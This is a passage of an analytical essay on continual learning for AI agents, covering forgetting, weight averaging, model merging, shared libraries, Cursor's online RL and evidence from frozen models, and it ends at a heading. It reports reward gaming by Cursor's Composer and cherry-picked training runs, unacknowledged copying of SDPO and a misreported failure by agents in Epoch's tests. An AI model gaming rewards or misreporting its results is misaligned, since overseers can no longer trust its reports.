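| *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) | 8 billion | Two rounds of simulated user feedback |
| Replay | 10 billion | One new collection of text |
| Editing its own weights | 27 billion | One improvement at a time |

The experiments use small models and short sequences of updates. An agent that updated its weights after every working day would make about 125 updates in six months. *In-Cell Learning* shows why a good result after one or two updates may not last. Its method confines each weight to a narrow range, so the file the developer ships never changes. After learning three more tasks, the model retained only 31% of its recall of the first task. If recall kept falling at that rate, less than 1% would remain after twelve further tasks.

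Each update could also learn only about 82.5% as much as the one before. At that rate, twelve updates use up 90% of all the model can ever learn. This second limit comes from the narrow range and may not apply to other methods, but the forgetting is the ordinary kind. The four tasks were very similar in form, so the experiment provides little evidence about how teaching a model programming would affect its French.

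*Different Feedback, Different Updates* had better results, though over only two rounds, far fewer than 125. In the first round, the Chinese model Qwen3-8B trained on logs of past conversations. In the second, it worked on new tasks and trained on feedback from a simulated user. It improved both times, as did the versions that used competing methods. The second round matters more because the feedback was on the model's own recent work, as it would be in a job.

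Composer is the main example of a widely used model that is updated frequently. Cursor's regression tests should catch serious forgetting of programming skills. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how much Composer retains from one month to the next, and a programming agent can forget much of what it knows about history or medicine without its users noticing.

A second paper from November 2026, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, begins to compare updates to an agent's weights directly with updates to its notes, testing both on the same sequence of tasks. It suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve how an agent uses the experience it has kept, and recommends developing both kinds of update together. On this evidence, one of the best uses of weight updates may be to make an agent better at using its notes.

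### Is forgetting the main obstacle?

The most optimistic view is that the hard part is done, because pretraining and long contexts already give models two very large memories, and they lack only a way to move lessons from the context window into the weights. Some people call this a "continual learning overhang", because models may have built up abilities that a fairly small advance would release all at once. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has estimated the remaining work at "three or four or five" important papers.

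Engram's founders make a more practical case in their interview with Sequoia Capital. To search its notes, an agent has to know what to look for. An employee who hears about a colleague's project may remember something related that nobody asked about, and Lin thinks such associations can form only in the weights. Biderman adds that a model trained on a team's documents can use 100 tokens to answer a question that the best general models would need 100,000 tokens of searching and reading to answer. He gives no measurements for this. If it holds for common questions, a lot of training would be justified even if the answers were no better.

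The argument about associations is reasonable but unproven. A harness could also search for related notes without being asked, and a model with the whole record in its context window can notice connections. Biderman himself says nobody knows which knowledge should go into the weights and which outside, and that it is "pretty hard" to keep training a model on such data without destroying it.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, thinks the excitement over Nested Learning is misplaced. He told Transformer that the idea was not new and that such models were "probably just" forgetting a little less. His main objection is that people still do much of the learning for the model by choosing and packaging the data and designing the rules for which parts of the network to update. To learn as a person does, a model would have to collect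 examples from its own experience, work out what problem it was facing and add the lesson to what it knew. Google's tests showed that Hope was better at retaining information, but did not measure whether it could acquire new skills in the real world.

Cursor's experience supports his view. Its engineers originally excluded attempts in which Composer called a tool incorrectly from the training data. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts carried no penalty. People had to notice this and put the examples back. The choice of data caused the problem, since the update procedure had worked as designed. A related difficulty is that the long texts used to train models are mostly books and documents, which rarely show someone making mistakes, getting feedback and improving. Developers who want a model to learn from its work may first have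 to collect records that show this process.

Liu is much more hopeful about a narrower problem, sorting things into categories. Here a network has to avoid forgetting, and it also has to distinguish between categories it learned at different times. A network that learns to tell invoices from receipts in March and contracts from letters in April has never had to tell an invoice from a contract, even if it forgets nothing. Momeni and Liu describe a method that solves both problems by leaving the network unchanged. The frozen model turns each document into a list of numbers, and the system stores the average list for each category. It puts each new document in the category with the nearest average. Adding a category adds one average and leaves the others untouched, and the order of the documents doesn't affect the averages.

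A refined version of this method matches the accuracy of a model trained on all the categories together, which is normally the upper limit for continual learning. In *Is Continual Learning Easy with a Foundation Model?*, the abstract of a talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu asks whether continual learning becomes easy once the underlying model is good enough.

This result is awkward for the weights claim. The best-established solution to forgetting keeps θ fixed and changes only s, the saved state, so on sorting tasks a frozen model with a good store loses nothing. It works because pretraining has already taught the model to distinguish the differences that matter. Momeni and Liu ask what happens when it hasn't. If a frozen model cannot represent what makes one clip more enjoyable than another, no set of averages will separate them, and the weights, or some other trained part,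 would have to change.

Liu's two positions are therefore consistent. Adding a category to a well-trained model is easy, but nobody has yet shown a model learning a trade from unsorted experience. Lin expects the breakthrough to be an "intern" that gets better as people teach it over time, but she says everybody is still waiting to see one.

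## Can the learning of separate copies be combined?

Suppose that Lin's intern existed and a company put a thousand copies of it to work, each in a different office. After a year, each copy would have learned things the others had not. To share what they had learned, the developer could average the copies' weights, let them read one another's records, train a central model on their outputs, or collect data from their work and retrain the model they all came from. Researchers and companies have tried versions of all four.

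### Averaging the weights

The standard method of averaging was designed for mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models for tasks such as predicting the next word on a keyboard without uploading what people typed. Their version of federated learning, called federated averaging, uses a random selection of phones in each round and combines the weights they return:

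w ← Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights from phone k, nₖ for the number of examples on that phone, and n for the total number of examples. A phone with 300 examples counts three times as much as a phone with 100. Then the next round begins.

If each phone takes only one training step per round, using all its data, the result matches one step of ordinary training on everybody's data. But sending weights back and forth is slow, so McMahan and colleagues let the phones train for longer between averages, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. With longer training, averaging is no longer guaranteed to match ordinary training, because the average of two good neural networks can be arbitrarily bad.

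A network with one input x and two hidden units shows why. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. With hidden weights (1, −1), the first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones, so the network outputs |x|, the size of x without its sign. With (−1, 1), the units swap roles and the network still outputs |x|. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs 0 for every input.

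Nothing in the training determines which unit does which job. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten jobs to ten units, all producing the same output, so two large networks that start from different random weights will almost never end up with the same arrangement. McMahan and colleagues saw the effect when they trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. Averaging the networks gave a bad model when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, the average did better on the full collection of images than either network.

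### Why a common start helps

Starting from the same weights gives each unit the same role in every copy before the copies separate. Suppose two copies of the small network both start at (0.5, −0.5), which computes half of |x|. The first trains only on positive numbers and learns (1, −0.5), while the second trains only on negative numbers and learns (0.5, −1). Their average, (0.75, −0.75), is imperfect for both kinds of number, but its mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1 is 0.0625, half that of either copy. If both copies continue training from the average and are then averaged again, the result is (0.875, −0.875), and the error in the weights halves with each further round.

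Adding the two copies' changes would have worked even better. The first copy raised one weight by 0.5 and the second lowered the other by 0.5, so adding both changes gives (1, −1), the exact answer. However, if both copies had received positive numbers, both would have raised the first weight by 0.5, and the sum would have overshot to 1.5. Adding therefore exaggerates lessons that several copies share, although it avoids the problem that averaging weakens lessons only one copy has learned. Some newer merging methods, such as TIES and DARE, trim or rescale each copy's changes before combining them to reduce such conflicts.

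Starting from the same weights may matter less when copies exchange weights many times. In *Decentralized federated learning of deep neural networks on non-iid data* (2021), participants exchanged models with one another for hundreds of rounds, without a central server, and reached high accuracy even when they started from different weights. Repeated averaging probably aligns the networks gradually, which a single merger at the end of a year could not do.

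Copies of a commercial language model all start from the same weights, so they would already have this advantage. But a shared starting point doesn't help if the copies have learned contradictory things. The two predictors in the Black and White problem, with weights of 2.5 and −2.5, could both have started from 0, and averaging them would still have produced a useless weight of 0.

### Merging more than two copies

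Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what happens as the number of merged models grows. They took the Chinese Qwen2.5 models, in seven sizes from half a billion to 72 billion weights, and trained nine specialists from each: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming. They then tested 10,866 merged models, using four merging methods. For a given size of model, the average loss followed

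L = L∞ + A / (k + b)

where k is the number of specialists merged, L∞ is the level that the loss approaches as k grows, A sets how much merging can help, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, merging two specialists achieves half of all the improvement that merging could ever bring, five achieve 80% and nine achieve 89%. In the measurements, the curve flattened after about five or six.

This levelling off comes from the averaging, whereas the diminishing returns discussed earlier set in because a millionth copy rarely meets a case that the other copies have all missed. Each specialist's changes consist of a part that all the specialists share and a part of its own. Averaging preserves the shared part, while the random variation from the rest shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Once that variation is small, adding another specialist helps little.

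That is a problem for rare lessons, which are the strongest reason to run many copies. If one copy in a thousand has learned something useful, averaging all the copies equally keeps only a thousandth of that copy's change. The lesson will probably be lost unless someone notices it and gives that copy extra weight. Wang and colleagues did not test this directly, since they never merged more than nine models.

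Their results are more encouraging for a laboratory with a few strong specialists. The merged models came close to a single model trained on all nine fields, and merging took negligible computation. Larger models were also easier to merge, and the choice of method mattered less for them. But the specialists had learned from tidy solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and the score measured how well the merged model predicted such text. A year of work in different offices would be much messier training data.

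### Copying a skill without blending it

Another option is to keep each lesson in its own part of the network and copy only that part. Several of the systems that Soltoggio and colleagues review do this. Others share different things. For example, radiology agents that learn to locate anatomical landmarks in scans have exchanged selected examples, and robots have shared records of dangerous actions so that they did not all have to make the same mistakes.

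Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks*, built a group in which every agent has the same network, with random weights that never change. For each task an agent learns a mask, which switches some of the connections off. The agents exchange masks in four steps:

1. An agent that starts a task asks all the others about it and reports its own score.
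2. Agents that score at least 10% higher on that task reply.
3. The first agent requests the mask of whichever agent scored best.
4. It receives the mask and continues training from there.

The researchers compared one agent with groups of 4 and 12 on 16 tasks in a simulated branching maze. Early in training, a group of n agents scored up to about n times as much as the lone agent. This advantage shrank as the lone agent learned the remaining tasks. The groups reached most target scores above about 30% more than n times as fast as the lone agent.

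A speed-up greater than n could mean that the skills reinforced one another, since an agent can build a new mask partly from old ones. That would support the claim that pooling makes agents more general. A simpler explanation is that when several agents try the same task, the group keeps the best result, so one agent's bad luck matters less. In a second test with only three tasks, the lone agent and the group of 4 got stuck on poor solutions, while the group of 12 did not. The larger group's advantage there came from more attempts at the same tasks rather than from a wider range of skills.

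The exchange also worked over poor connections. When simulated faults blocked about 95% of queries, each agent still received 16 masks on average, compared with 28 on a perfect network, because agents whose queries failed kept learning and tried again later.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), two of whom also co-wrote the review by Soltoggio and colleagues, worked with far more tasks in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*. Their 102 tasks involve sorting images into 5,033 categories in total, such as kinds of flower or room. In the main comparison, 51 agents with the same frozen image-recognition network learned two tasks each. For each task, an agent trained a small module and sent it to the others, along with information that helps them recognise the task. This took less than 2 megabytes per task. At the end, every agent could do all 102 tasks.

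| What the agents shared | Agents | Tasks | Speed-up over one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 4 or 12 | 16 in a maze | More than the number of agents for most targets above 30% |
| Masks | 4 or 12 | 3 on a grid | Smaller |
| Modules | 51 | 102 image tasks | Almost 51 times |

Ge and colleagues calculated the last figure from the number of arithmetic operations, counting each byte sent as 1,000 operations, so it is not a measured time. Average accuracy was between 67% and 72%, depending on the version. A single agent that learned all 102 tasks by itself was exactly as accurate, so in this test sharing saved a great deal of time but did not improve accuracy.

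In a separate experiment, an agent had to recognise indoor scenes from only three pictures per category. It reached an accuracy of 52% when it started from random weights and 71% when it started from weights already learned for similar rooms. With all the training pictures, the gap narrowed to 86% against 89%. In a similar test with office and household products, starting from learned weights gave no gain with three pictures. One agent's learning can therefore make another's easier, at least when the tasks are closely related and examples are scarce.

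Separate modules cannot overwrite one another, but the agent has to choose the right one. After 102 tasks, the better of two methods identified the correct task for 87% of images, and errors became more frequent as the number of tasks grew. Ge and colleagues estimate that the design could handle about 500 tasks. Nath and colleagues avoided the problem by telling their agents which task they faced. Each of their agents also queries every other agent, so 12 agents send 132 queries per round and a million would send about a trillion. Soltoggio and colleagues suggest that large groups will need hubs and a way to find out which agent has what knowledge.

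### A library that different models can read

Masks and modules work only for agents with the same underlying network, whereas any capable language model can read a note. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested in *FLEX* whether one model's notes are useful to another. A frozen agent attempts practice problems several times. A second agent checks the attempts against the known answer and explains in general terms what went wrong. A third adds the lesson to a library, merges it with a similar entry or discards it as a duplicate. In the tests on contest mathematics and chemistry, the library had separate levels for broad strategies, methods and specific facts. The library stores successes apart from warnings, and the first agent can consult it while working.

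In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 studied 49 old problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and then took the 2025 papers. The same agent solved 63.3% of the problems with its library and 50.0% without it. The paper's headline gain of 23 points is larger because it is measured against the plain model, which solved 40.0%.

Cai and colleagues then gave each model the libraries that other models had written. The chemistry task is to work out which ingredients would produce a given molecule.

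| Test and model | No library | Own library | Best borrowed library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 66.7%, from DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Mathematics: DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 66.7%, from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Chemistry: GPT-5 | 12% | 16% | 18%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Chemistry: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 18% | 23%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Chemistry: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 30% | 30%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro |

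The differences between using a model's own library and a borrowed one are too small to mean much, because the contest has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and the chemistry test has only 100 questions. But borrowed libraries helped in all ten combinations the researchers tried. In one, a small model, Qwen3-8B, supplied the notes, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B used them to predict the effects of mutations in proteins. This is good evidence that one model's written lessons can help a quite different model.

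*FLEX* is weaker evidence for pooling on a large scale, because each library came from one model. Cai and colleagues suggest combining libraries from several sources, but they tested only one library at a time. Some of the benefit may also come from receiving any advice, even if it is unrelated to the problem. When Qin and colleagues gave research agents advice from unrelated problems, it helped some of them about as much as relevant advice did. *FLEX* did not test agents with an unrelated library.

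A larger library also doesn't always help much with new problems. Over five rounds of practice on school arithmetic problems, the library grew from 1,001 to 1,904 entries. Accuracy on the practice problems rose from 81.2% to 94.2%, but accuracy on new ones rose only from 81.3% to 83.3%. A company would benefit more from a larger library if its problems often recurred.

### Training one model on many teachers

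Distillation can combine models that have different architectures, and it can pass on skills that nobody has put into words. The central model trains to match a teacher's output for each input, so the order of the teacher's hidden units no longer matters. The networks with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both output |x| for every input x, so a central model that learns from both will compute |x| too.

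Contradictory teachers are still a problem. In the Black and White example, one copy predicts black with 92% confidence and the other with 8%. A student trained equally on both, with no input indicating which region it is in, will settle on 50%, just as the averaged weights did. If its input includes the last colour seen, it can learn when each teacher is right. Distillation therefore requires recording the circumstances as well as the teachers' answers.

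Laboratories already use the method to combine specialists. According to its 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate models for fields such as mathematics, programming and search, then trained the final model on material they generated. That model was only slightly weaker than the specialists in their own fields, and further reinforcement learning almost closed the gap. This makes Millidge's "hive mind" look more feasible, but DeepSeek's specialists learned in the laboratory, where the company controlled their tasks and could generate as much data as it wanted.

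Distilling the experience of copies at work would be harder. The developer would need examples of situations where a copy outperforms the central model, and those examples usually belong to a customer. Soltoggio and colleagues point out that distillation can require agents to share data, although some newer methods use synthetic examples to protect privacy. Deployed copies are also still frozen, so they have little to distil yet.

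### Learning from what users accept

Retraining on usage data avoids the merging problem because all the copies run on the same weights. The developer collects data from each session and uses it to update those weights centrally. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor does this for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit.

In a simplified version of their method, the model earns 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

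0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. Millions of small decisions by users show which suggestions are good, so nobody has to specify this.

The method needs new reactions to suggestions after each update, because the calculation assumes that those suggestions came from the model being trained. Cursor therefore has to release each new version before it can collect the data for the next step.

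Composer, Cursor's programming agent, learns in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues explain that a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer, so real sessions contain information that practice environments lack. They also show how pooled training can teach every copy the same bad habit. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user a question, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Composer would have edited much less often if the engineers had not noticed and changed the reward.

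Cursor's tests show that data from many users can improve a widely used model within hours. They do not measure how much pooling the data contributed, because they compare a new version of the model with an old one. To find out, Cursor could train one model on sessions from a single large customer and another on the same number of sessions from many customers, then test both on a new customer's work.

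### Model releases as a slow learner

Most other providers release a new model only every few months, as the account of Tab points out. But even though each model is frozen, a series of releases already learns from use, much like a continual learner that pools its experience. People publish code they wrote with the last model and articles about its mistakes, and some users let the developer train on their sessions. Part of this material is used to train the next model. Every copy of the new model then has what was learned, and the developer checks that earlier abilities have been kept.

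People do much of the work in this process. They decide what to collect, which failures deserve new practice tasks and when the result is good enough to release. Most of what any one copy works out is never included in a release.

The process is also slow. With a release every 90 days, a lesson learned at a random moment waits 45 days on average for the next release, even if training takes no time. In the earlier example of a change in tax law, a pool of 1,000 copies needed about five weeks to encounter the new problem, while a million copies needed less than an hour. With the wait for the next release, the total is about 80 days for the smaller pool and 45 for the larger one, so having a thousand times as many copies cuts the delay by less than half.

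If releases came every five hours, as Composer's can, the smaller pool would still need five weeks, but the larger one would need only a few hours. Frequent updates therefore most benefit the company with the most users, which supports Patel's prediction that the returns to being ahead will accelerate. But the calculation overstates the benefit of fast retraining because it assumes that a model can learn from one encounter, and a single unusual case would have little effect in Cursor's large batches. A shared library can make such a case available to other copies at once, if an agent recognises its importance and writes it down.

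### Lessons that conflict and data that customers keep

Retraining on everyone's data can also hide real differences between users. Suppose two companies send the same number of requests, but programmers at the first accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time and programmers at the second accept it only 10% of the time. If the model cannot distinguish the companies, the overall acceptance rate is 25%, and making the suggestion earns nothing on average. If it can, it will make the suggestion only at the first company, where each one earns an average of 0.15 points.

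Every form of pooling needs a way to match what was learned to the cases where it applies. A note about a supplier has to name that supplier, and a system with separate modules has to choose the right one. Copies that average their weights can choose which other copies to average with. *Decentralized federated learning of deep neural networks on non-iid data* describes a method called PENS, which finds participants with similar data and has them train together. PENS was more accurate than the other practical methods in the comparison, and nearly as accurate as a version that had perfect information about everyone's data. But grouping similar copies gives up some of the variety that made pooling attractive.

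The details that keep a lesson from being applied too widely are often the ones a customer wants to keep private. For example, a note about a supplier's invoices reveals who the supplier is. Federated learning reduces this risk only partly. McMahan and colleagues note that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less, but it can still reveal a lot. In a simple model that treats a message as an unordered set of words, which weights change reveals exactly which words the user typed. Combining many users' updates before anyone inspects them makes a user's words harder to reconstruct, but also makes a harmful update harder to trace.

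Commercial pressure favours sharing data. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* suggests that laboratories may withhold their best models from companies that refuse to allow training on their sessions. A bank or hospital that cannot share its data might then have to accept a weaker model, and the pool of shared training data would lose the experience of its industry.

### The cost of separate weights

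If lessons conflict or data must stay private, an alternative is to give each customer a separate model. Patel estimates that this could take over 100 times as much computation for an individual user, because a processor has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can use them. When thousands of streams of text run on the same weights, they share the work of fetching.

A rough calculation for DeepSeek V3 gives a figure of about that size. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so a processor running a single stream has to fetch 37 billion weights per token. When the processor runs 2,400 streams together, they use nearly all the weights between them, so it fetches about 671 billion weights to produce 2,400 tokens, or 0.28 billion per token.

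| Streams sharing one set of weights | Weights fetched per token | Cost compared with 2,400 streams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 billion | 132 times |
| 100 | About 6.7 billion | 24 times |
| 1,000 | 0.67 billion | 2.4 times |
| 2,400 | 0.28 billion | The same |

The calculation leaves out other costs, such as memory for each stream's context, but it shows why the penalty depends so much on a customer's size. A company running a thousand agents at once could have its own weights for little more than twice the normal cost, whereas one person could hardly justify them.

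The penalty is much smaller if each customer's lessons fit into an adapter, because all customers can then share the main weights. Suppose each adapter has about 0.3 billion weights, or 0.8% of the number used for one token. Even if each of the 2,400 streams has a different adapter, the system fetches about 0.58 billion weights per token, roughly twice the normal amount. Keeping separate notes for each customer adds even less overhead, although the model has to process them in its context window.

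These costs favour a mixed system, with common skills in shared weights and local knowledge in adapters or notes. They also make full merging less urgent. If only large organisations can afford their own weights, a laboratory may have hundreds of separately trained models to combine rather than millions. But each model would have been trained on an organisation's confidential work, and that organisation might not want competitors to benefit from it.

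### Teams of agents

Whether a team of agents does better than one is a separate question, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the answer depends on the task. Teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where the members could work on different parts at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

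These results measure how well agents work together, but not whether one agent does its next job better because of something another has learned. Ten agents might interfere with one another on a single project and still benefit from a shared library when they work on ten separate projects.

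## What the achievements of frozen models show

Combining what separate copies have learned is worthwhile only if agents need to learn during use. The best reason to doubt that they do is how much AI achieved in 2026, even though no general model that learns during use had been announced. Commercially available models matched specialists at physics calculations, and Anthropic's models helped settle two famous problems in mathematics. How far these results count against the persistence claim depends on what each required.

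### Two theorems

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below any number x is never off by much more than √x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000, well under the square root of a trillion, which is a million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines, probably more Lean than people had ever written, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

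Alpöge had been collecting tools for the problem since his student days. He had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the matching situation in the full problem. Mathematicians had long since proved an analogue of the hypothesis using a method that resembles differentiating a polynomial many times, but nobody can differentiate a whole number. As a substitute, Claude proposed a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, which come from an area where Alpöge had little expertise.

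Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof does not mean AGI has arrived, because an AGI would not have needed a gifted mathematician to guide it for months. His point also matters for the persistence claim, because Alpöge certainly kept learning throughout. He could remember which approaches had failed and decide what to try next. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do with a partner who has a long memory, but weaker evidence that long memory is unnecessary.

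Twelve days later, Anthropic released a result produced with less human guidance. A linear operator transforms vectors, as a matrix does. For example, the shift operator turns the endless sequence (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, …). The sequences that begin with zero form an invariant subspace of this operator, because it turns each of them into a sequence that also begins with zero. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Anthropic's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

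*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean proof themselves and ran it through three independent checkers.

This weakens Marcus's objection, at least for mathematics. But the problem suited an agent without lasting memory unusually well. It can be stated in one sentence, it didn't depend on anything about a particular workplace, the literature already contained similar operators on more general spaces, and a program can check a proposed proof.

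It is also unclear whether the weights stayed fixed in either case. Alpöge works at Anthropic and may have had access to unreleased models, and the phrase "internal research model" does not specify how the model worked. A model's weights have changed during a proof before. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof kept training on variations of the contest problems while it was trying to solve them.

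### Fifty calculations in physics

The physics results are cleaner evidence because the researchers used the models as released. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, solved 49 with web search and 46 without it. Each setup had only one run, so the difference may be due to chance.

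One problem concerns when information starts to escape from a certain kind of black hole. To solve it in four dimensions, the agent had to find a related paper that solved it in five, adapt the paper's equations and solve them numerically near points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day for the problem. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

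The token counts show how little memory the work took. With web access, Astra used 2.93 million tokens of uncached input and wrote 0.92 million over all 50 problems. That comes to

(2,930,000 + 920,000) / 50 = 77,000 tokens per problem

which is less than a tenth of its context window. The total cost was $116, or $2.33 per problem. A day of expert work can therefore fit easily into one session, and for such work the persistence claim is false. The experiment provides no evidence about work that builds up over months, because every problem was separate.

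Chandra and colleagues also describe what the agents still lack, drawing on their own experience and conversations rather than measurements. Good physicists who get stuck switch to a simpler but equally interesting problem, and agents are bad at this. When asked for new problems, the agents focus on details that people find dull. Physicists develop a taste for good problems over years, so lasting learning could matter here. But this taste is useful to thousands of physicists, and a laboratory could afford to train it into a model in advance if it knew how to score it.

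The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". All three achievements have results that can be definitely tested, so the persistence claim is easiest to defend for work whose results nobody can test quickly.

### What a loss curve measures

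Individual achievements might be lucky choices of problem, so defenders of scaling also look at trends. The usual measure is pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleagues found that loss falls as a power of the computation C used in training:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

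Ten times as much computation reduces pretraining loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much reduces it by about 29%. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published newer curves of pretraining loss and capability in November 2026, and Kaplan did so in December.

A loss curve that keeps falling is a good reason to expect larger frozen models to keep improving, but it is much weaker evidence about learning on the job. Pretraining text comes from millions of unrelated sources, so a model can reach a very low average loss without having to use what it learned in one office five months earlier. When a capability curve covers several releases, part of its rise may come from the slow learning that happens between them, because each new model has usually trained on more recent data as well as with more computation.

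The 2020 study also measured loss at different positions in the context window, and found that models predict later tokens better because they have more preceding text to use. Researchers could address the dispute directly by making the same measurement on a year of records from one workplace. If the model's predictions of the staff's decisions kept improving as the record grew from one month to six, that would support Amodei's view that reading can replace learning on the job. If its predictions stopped improving after a few weeks while a new employee's continued to improve, that would support Patel's view.

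### An attempt to rediscover a training method

Problems in AI research are less clearly defined than a well-posed calculation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared their methods with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had published too recently for it to be in either model's training data.

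In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, much like the self-distillation that Patel favours for moving lessons into the weights. The agents were in effect looking for part of the continual learner that some forecasters expect automated researchers to invent.

They did not find one. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. With equal running time, and without the parts that broke the rules, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

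Both agents also repeated almost identical training runs and reported the luckiest one. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance alone moves a score up or down by about one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their results.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

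A lack of information therefore cannot fully explain the gap, and a better memory for facts would not have closed it. Someone who has run hundreds of such experiments can often tell a bad idea from a mistake in the code, and Fable 5.1 may have lacked this practical skill. The two sides dispute whether it would have to gain the skill in use or could get it from more training beforehand, and the study doesn't show which is right.

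*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern from two case studies. Agents make progress when a program can verify success, but much of AI research can't be checked this way. This gap may not last long, since METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

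### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of about 16% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index appeared eight months earlier. The agents had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project, as The Decoder reports, and a second agent criticised their drafts as a demanding client would.

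The 84% failure rate is weak support for Patel, because freelancers usually start with a brief and know little else about the client. The human professionals didn't have six months of experience in the client's office to draw on, so most of the failures must come from some other weakness, such as poor visual judgement or trouble with the software. The sixfold improvement came from better models and tools, without lasting learning by the agents.

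Office work at one organisation is closer to what Patel has in mind. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have sent back every piece of work.

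In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Astra could have avoided this reasoning mistake without months of experience at Epoch. The graphic design task is more relevant to learning. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple, clear one. Since the model had the examples, it seems to have lacked the kind of tacit skill that Patel says text conveys badly. The cause could equally be a general weakness in design that a later model will not have.

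There is some evidence of such progress. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 was good enough at basic charts for Epoch to drop that task from the test and partly automate it. Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

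### Thirty games without improvement

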